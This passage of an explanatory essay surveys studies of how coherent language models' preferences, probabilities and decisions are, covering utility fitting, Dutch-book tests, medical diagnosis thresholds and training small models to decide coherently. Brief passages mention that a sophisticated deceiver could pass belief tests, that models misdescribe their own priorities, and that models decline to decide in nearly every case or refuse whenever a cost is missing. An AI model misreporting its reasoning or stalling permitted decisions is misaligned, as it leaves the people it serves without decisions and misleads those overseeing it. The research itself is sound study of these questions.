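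Most organisations that use an AI did not build it, however. A hospital that rents a language model usually cannot retrain it, but it can give the model instructions, ask it the same question in two ways, or run a separate program to check whether the model's probabilities add up. These are an analyst's methods, and "prescriptive" describes them well. The difference between people and machines is also one of degree, since people can learn new habits and Baron counts teaching as prescription.

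When designers can rebuild an agent, it is harder to tell whether a change has helped. Even an analyst's questions can create the consistency he is looking for, and designers can go much further by changing an AI's preferences until it satisfies every axiom and approves of them all. It would then pass Gilboa's test, but so would an AI trained to approve of the opposite rules. Evidence that coherence had helped would have to come from how the people the AI serves fared, such as whether the purchasing agent's firm paid less or the hospital's patients got better treatment.

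## What tests of language models show about coherence

It helps to know how coherent current AI systems are, whether one expects them to satisfy the coherence axioms, hopes they will, fears they will, or only wants them to use the axioms as an aid. Language models are easier to test than people because researchers can ask one model thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation, so that no answer influences the next.

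### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

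They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average for x is 1 higher than for y and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better such utilities predict choices that the researchers set aside, the closer the language model is to having a single ranking.

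More capable models were more decisive, and a single set of utilities fitted their choices better. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of triples of options, compared with 25 per cent if choices were made by coin flip. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes. Omohundro predicted roughly this trend, though his reason probably doesn't explain it, since nobody had been exploiting these models' circular preferences.

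Later work found similar results for transitivity. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for a small open model to a perfect 1 for the OpenAI models it covers. The models scored lowest on independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom that people in the Ohio experiment were especially willing to follow once they saw that they had violated it.

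There is less evidence about the independence axiom. A small average error in a model's lottery utilities does not show how it would choose between Allais's gambles, because a very small difference in value can decide that choice. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a direct test of independence, but its prompts tell the model to maximise money. A model that follows this instruction has no reason to choose the Allais pair, so a good score does not show whether it would satisfy independence without that instruction.

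One result from 2025 suggests that language models may choose inconsistently over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models 1,000 dollars now or a larger sum later, and a hyperbolic curve fitted the choices better as the models got larger. On such a curve, a sum due in n months is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its face value. With k = 0.2, an agent prefers 110 dollars in 13 months to 100 in 12, but a year later it prefers 100 immediately to 110 in a month. The experiment did not test for such reversals, but a model that applied the same curve at every date would show them.

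Nor did coherence make the preferences good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Letting the model say "it depends"

A model that can answer only "A" or "B" has to produce a complete set of preferences. If it cannot rank two outcomes, it may choose at random and so look inconsistent, as Benavoli and colleagues prove for people in the same position. It may instead make the same choice every time, perhaps because of a detail of the wording, and so appear to have a preference.

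In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and added "equal preference" and "depends" as possible answers. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 per cent of answers were neutral. The remaining answers were more informative. For one large Llama model, allowing neutral answers in the comparisons but not in concrete dilemmas raised the correlation between the values it stated and the values it favoured in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

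This is good evidence that forced choices can hide gaps in a model's preferences, but it does not show that the rankings from 2025 were mostly an artefact, because "privacy or truthfulness?" is a vaguer question than a choice between two definite events. Companies may also have trained their models to answer "it depends" to questions about values, whatever the models would choose if pressed.

Rankings are also easier to keep consistent than amounts. If a model estimates that a customer would pay 100 dollars for a chair and 40 for a lamp, it should also estimate that she would pay 60 to exchange the lamp for the chair. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran checks of this kind and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. That is a problem for programs, such as DecisionFlow, that have a language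 model infer a client's utilities and then choose for her.

Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, translations and other writing, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Judges who did not know about the promises preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so their writing had room to improve.

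This result does not necessarily mean that the rankings are meaningless, since a conscientious translator would also do equally good work for any client. But it is evidence against treating them as goals that a model will work towards.

### A sure profit from stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the sure profit a bookmaker could make from the probabilities given by each of 15 language models. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return.

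In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. The last figure should have been 0.7833. A bookmaker who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a ticket on the third makes

(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

whatever the stock does.

The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with average Brier scores (the mean squared error) between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but coherence does not guarantee accuracy.

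Coherence also depended on the prompt. Irrelevant details could make a model ten times less coherent, so a user who adds background to a question may get a worse set of probabilities. Coherence varied with the logical relationship being tested, too. In the English questions of *OptimismBench* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never judged two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake people make about nuclear war. But when a probability should only have risen or only have fallen as some quantity increased, they reversed the order about 30 per cent of the time.

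### Whether the stated probability explains the decision

A model's probabilities could be coherent and still be unrelated to its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test whether the two are related in medical decisions. In one conversation, the model gives the probability that a patient has a disease. In another, it is given the same patient's case and diagnoses the disease, rules it out or declines to decide.

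Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If the 30 per cent reflects all the information the model uses about their risk, the disease should be equally common among those 40 and the other 60. If 20 of the 40 are ill but only 10 of the 60, the model used information in its diagnoses that it left out of the stated probability. Statisticians call the required property conditional independence, which means that once we know the probability, also knowing the diagnosis doesn't help us predict who is ill.

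The researchers do not need to know the model's utilities. Utilities can make the model more or less willing to diagnose, but they apply equally to all patients with the same probability. Among those patients, neither utilities nor random error can make the model diagnose the sick more often than the healthy. Even someone who chooses as prospect theory describes would pass the test, so it is a much weaker requirement than the expected utility axioms.

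The study covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants, with 200 cases of each. All the models failed on all four tasks, though mostly by small margins. Using a model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict who was ill reduced the squared error by an average of 5 per cent for both GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and DeepSeek-R1, 6 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15 per cent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Rounding could explain part of such a reduction, since a model that reports 30 per cent for anything between 25 and 35 may still make different decisions at the two ends of that range.

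A second requirement is that a model's choices shift towards diagnosis as its stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model which meets both requirements behaves just like a nearly rational agent who believes what the model reports. The reports could still be dishonest, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also meet both requirements.

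### Inferring the costs

If a model's stated probabilities roughly match its beliefs, its decisions show how it weighs different mistakes. A model that diagnoses a disease whenever it puts the chance above 20 per cent acts as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm, because the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal at that threshold (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred these weights for the same models and tasks, and also asked the models what weights they were using. The table shows the percentage of decisions that fitted each set of weights.

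| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |

The models described their own priorities badly. This comparison favors the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Some models also declined to decide in almost every case, and a very low cost of declining fits that pattern easily.

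The last column shows that GPT-5's decisions became perfectly consistent when the prompt included the probability it had given in another conversation. The decisions also implied different utilities, because the models declined less often. Stating a probability in the prompt therefore changed the models' apparent preferences, much as an analyst's questions can shape a client's preferences.

Telling a model which costs to use only partly worked. The inferred costs usually moved towards the stated ones, but some fell short and others overshot. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, 12.5 per cent moved the wrong way. A hospital that writes its priorities into a prompt should check the resulting decisions and not rely on the model's account of them.

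### Accepting work it cannot do

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could solve only half of the tasks. It saw 512 sequences of nine contracts and learned the result of each contract it accepted. All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after repeated failures.

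Given their own estimates, however, their decisions were close to rational. Each model mostly accepted a contract when its estimate was above some threshold, which could depend on how much it had earned. The threshold p gives its utilities, because at that point it should not care whether it accepts:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is its earnings so far. If a model with no earnings needs a 70 per cent chance, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3 ≈ −2.33. Losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one.

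Barkan and colleagues also report that every model's utility rises with its earnings, as it should, but the equation guarantees this for any thresholds between 0 and 1. Only the models' adherence to a threshold is therefore evidence of rationality. Even then, a model that accepts nearly everything will automatically adhere to a low threshold.

The apparent caution has another possible explanation. The prompt included an instruction to maximise profit and a warning that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. A model that has learned to discount its own estimates might sensibly require a stated probability of 70 per cent before accepting an even bet. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the contracts, although its stated estimates fell much less. Its profits rose, even though its choices had become less consistent with its stated probabilities by the strict standard.

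Researchers can also mistake a good strategy for a bias. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, had models and people bet on which colour of box hid a coin. People bet more when 9 of the 10 boxes were the same colour than when 6 were. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent of the maximum in both cases. That is nearly the best strategy if the only goal is the highest average score, since betting on the more common colour gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per point staked even when only 6 boxes share it. A statistical model fitted to the bets nevertheless indicated that the language models distorted probabilities more than people did, perhaps because their bets hardly varied with the odds.

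### One belief behind sixteen answers

Newer results are more favourable to the strongest models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, with the stakes described as a probability threshold, as the losses from two errors or as betting odds.

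Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. This is the interpretive use of decision theory that Buchak traces to Ramsey. For highly capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers correctly predicted the order of the others in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Adding a second number per case did not improve the predictions. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and changes of wording affected them far more.

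Reasoning before acting also seems to make agents' actions more consistent with their beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compares agents' actions with beliefs that researchers decoded from inside the network. After the agents reasoned, the gap between belief and action fell from 0.467 to 0.268 on one set of problems, and it also fell on the other two. The gap shrank even though the decoded beliefs became less certain.

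### Teaching the threshold

Many organisations cannot use the strongest models because their data must stay on their own computers or because each answer has to be cheap. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked whether small models can learn to decide coherently. Eric Horvitz, who had worked on Pathfinder, was one of the researchers.

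Every problem in the study has two actions, to act or to hold, and an event with probability p. Acting when the event would not have happened is a false positive and costs c_FP. Holding when it does happen is a false negative and costs c_FN. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)c_FP and the expected cost of holding is p × c_FN, so acting is at least as good when

(1 − p)c_FP ≤ p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives

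p ≥ p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

One case concerns a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. A college can offer academic support or wait. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The threshold is

p* = 100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.091,

so the college should offer support if it thinks there is at least a 9.1 per cent chance that she will drop out. If the costs were the other way round, the threshold would be 0.909, and the college should wait even if it thought she had a 60 per cent chance of dropping out.

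The same threshold can apply to different decisions, such as whether to take a bet that wins 1,000 or loses 100 and whether to pay an insurance premium of 100 against a loss of 1,100. The researchers wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets, gave each case five pairs of costs, and described every combination in eight ways. They first asked each model five times for the probability alone and averaged the answers. Then they presented the decision in a new conversation and asked for both a probability and an action.

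The six models were small, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, and came from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. When they had to answer without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated, compared with half for random choices. The costs also shifted the stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, although the price of academic support has no bearing on whether a student drops out. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, three of the six models made the wrong choice only 5 to 8 per cent of the time.

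The researchers trained each model using its own earlier probability as the correct belief and the action that follows from that probability as the correct decision. Some versions learned to give a short answer and others to write out the calculation. The short-answer training reduced errors in every model. It carried over well to new subjects, where the error rate was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar subjects for five of the six models. It carried over less well to new descriptions, and when the training had left out a whole type, such as both insurance and intervention problems, the models still got 16 to 43 per cent of those decisions wrong.

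Training on written calculations worked better when the descriptions were familiar, with errors below 2 per cent for three models. But on types of description they had not seen, three models did worse than their untrained versions did when reasoning step by step. The models had therefore only partly learned a general procedure, since someone who fully understood the threshold would find it as easily in a bet as in an insurance policy.

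The score measures whether a model's decision fits its belief and the costs it was given, either of which may be wrong. If a model gave the failing student a 5 per cent chance of dropping out and recommended waiting, its answer would count as correct. If a bank set the cost of blocking an honest customer, c_FP, to zero, the threshold would also be zero, and a coherent fraud detector would block every transaction.

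### Declining to decide

In the last part of the study, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence in half of the problems. In the student's case, the problem included the time needed to arrange the support, about 45 minutes, but not the cost of unnecessary support. The correct response was to state a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

Untrained models that answered at once correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was missing, in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Short-answer training raised this to 85 per cent for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93 per cent for the others. But the models trained for this task still chose the wrong action in 12 to 27 per cent of the complete problems, so the researchers split the work between two trained models. One checks whether the costs are given and passes complete problems to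 the other, which was trained to write out the calculation. For five of the six models, this combination got both steps right in 88 to 99 per cent of cases, more often than any single model did. For the smallest Gemma model, short-answer training alone was up to two percentage points better.

The firm whose managers had not decided what they would pay for better working conditions would want its purchasing agent to do this. But refusing whenever a cost is missing goes too far. Suppose the model estimates a 90 per cent chance that the student will drop out. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, and support has an expected cost of a tenth of the missing figure, the cost of unnecessary support. Support is better unless that figure is more than 9,000. A decision analyst would tell the college this and ask whether unnecessary support could cost so much.
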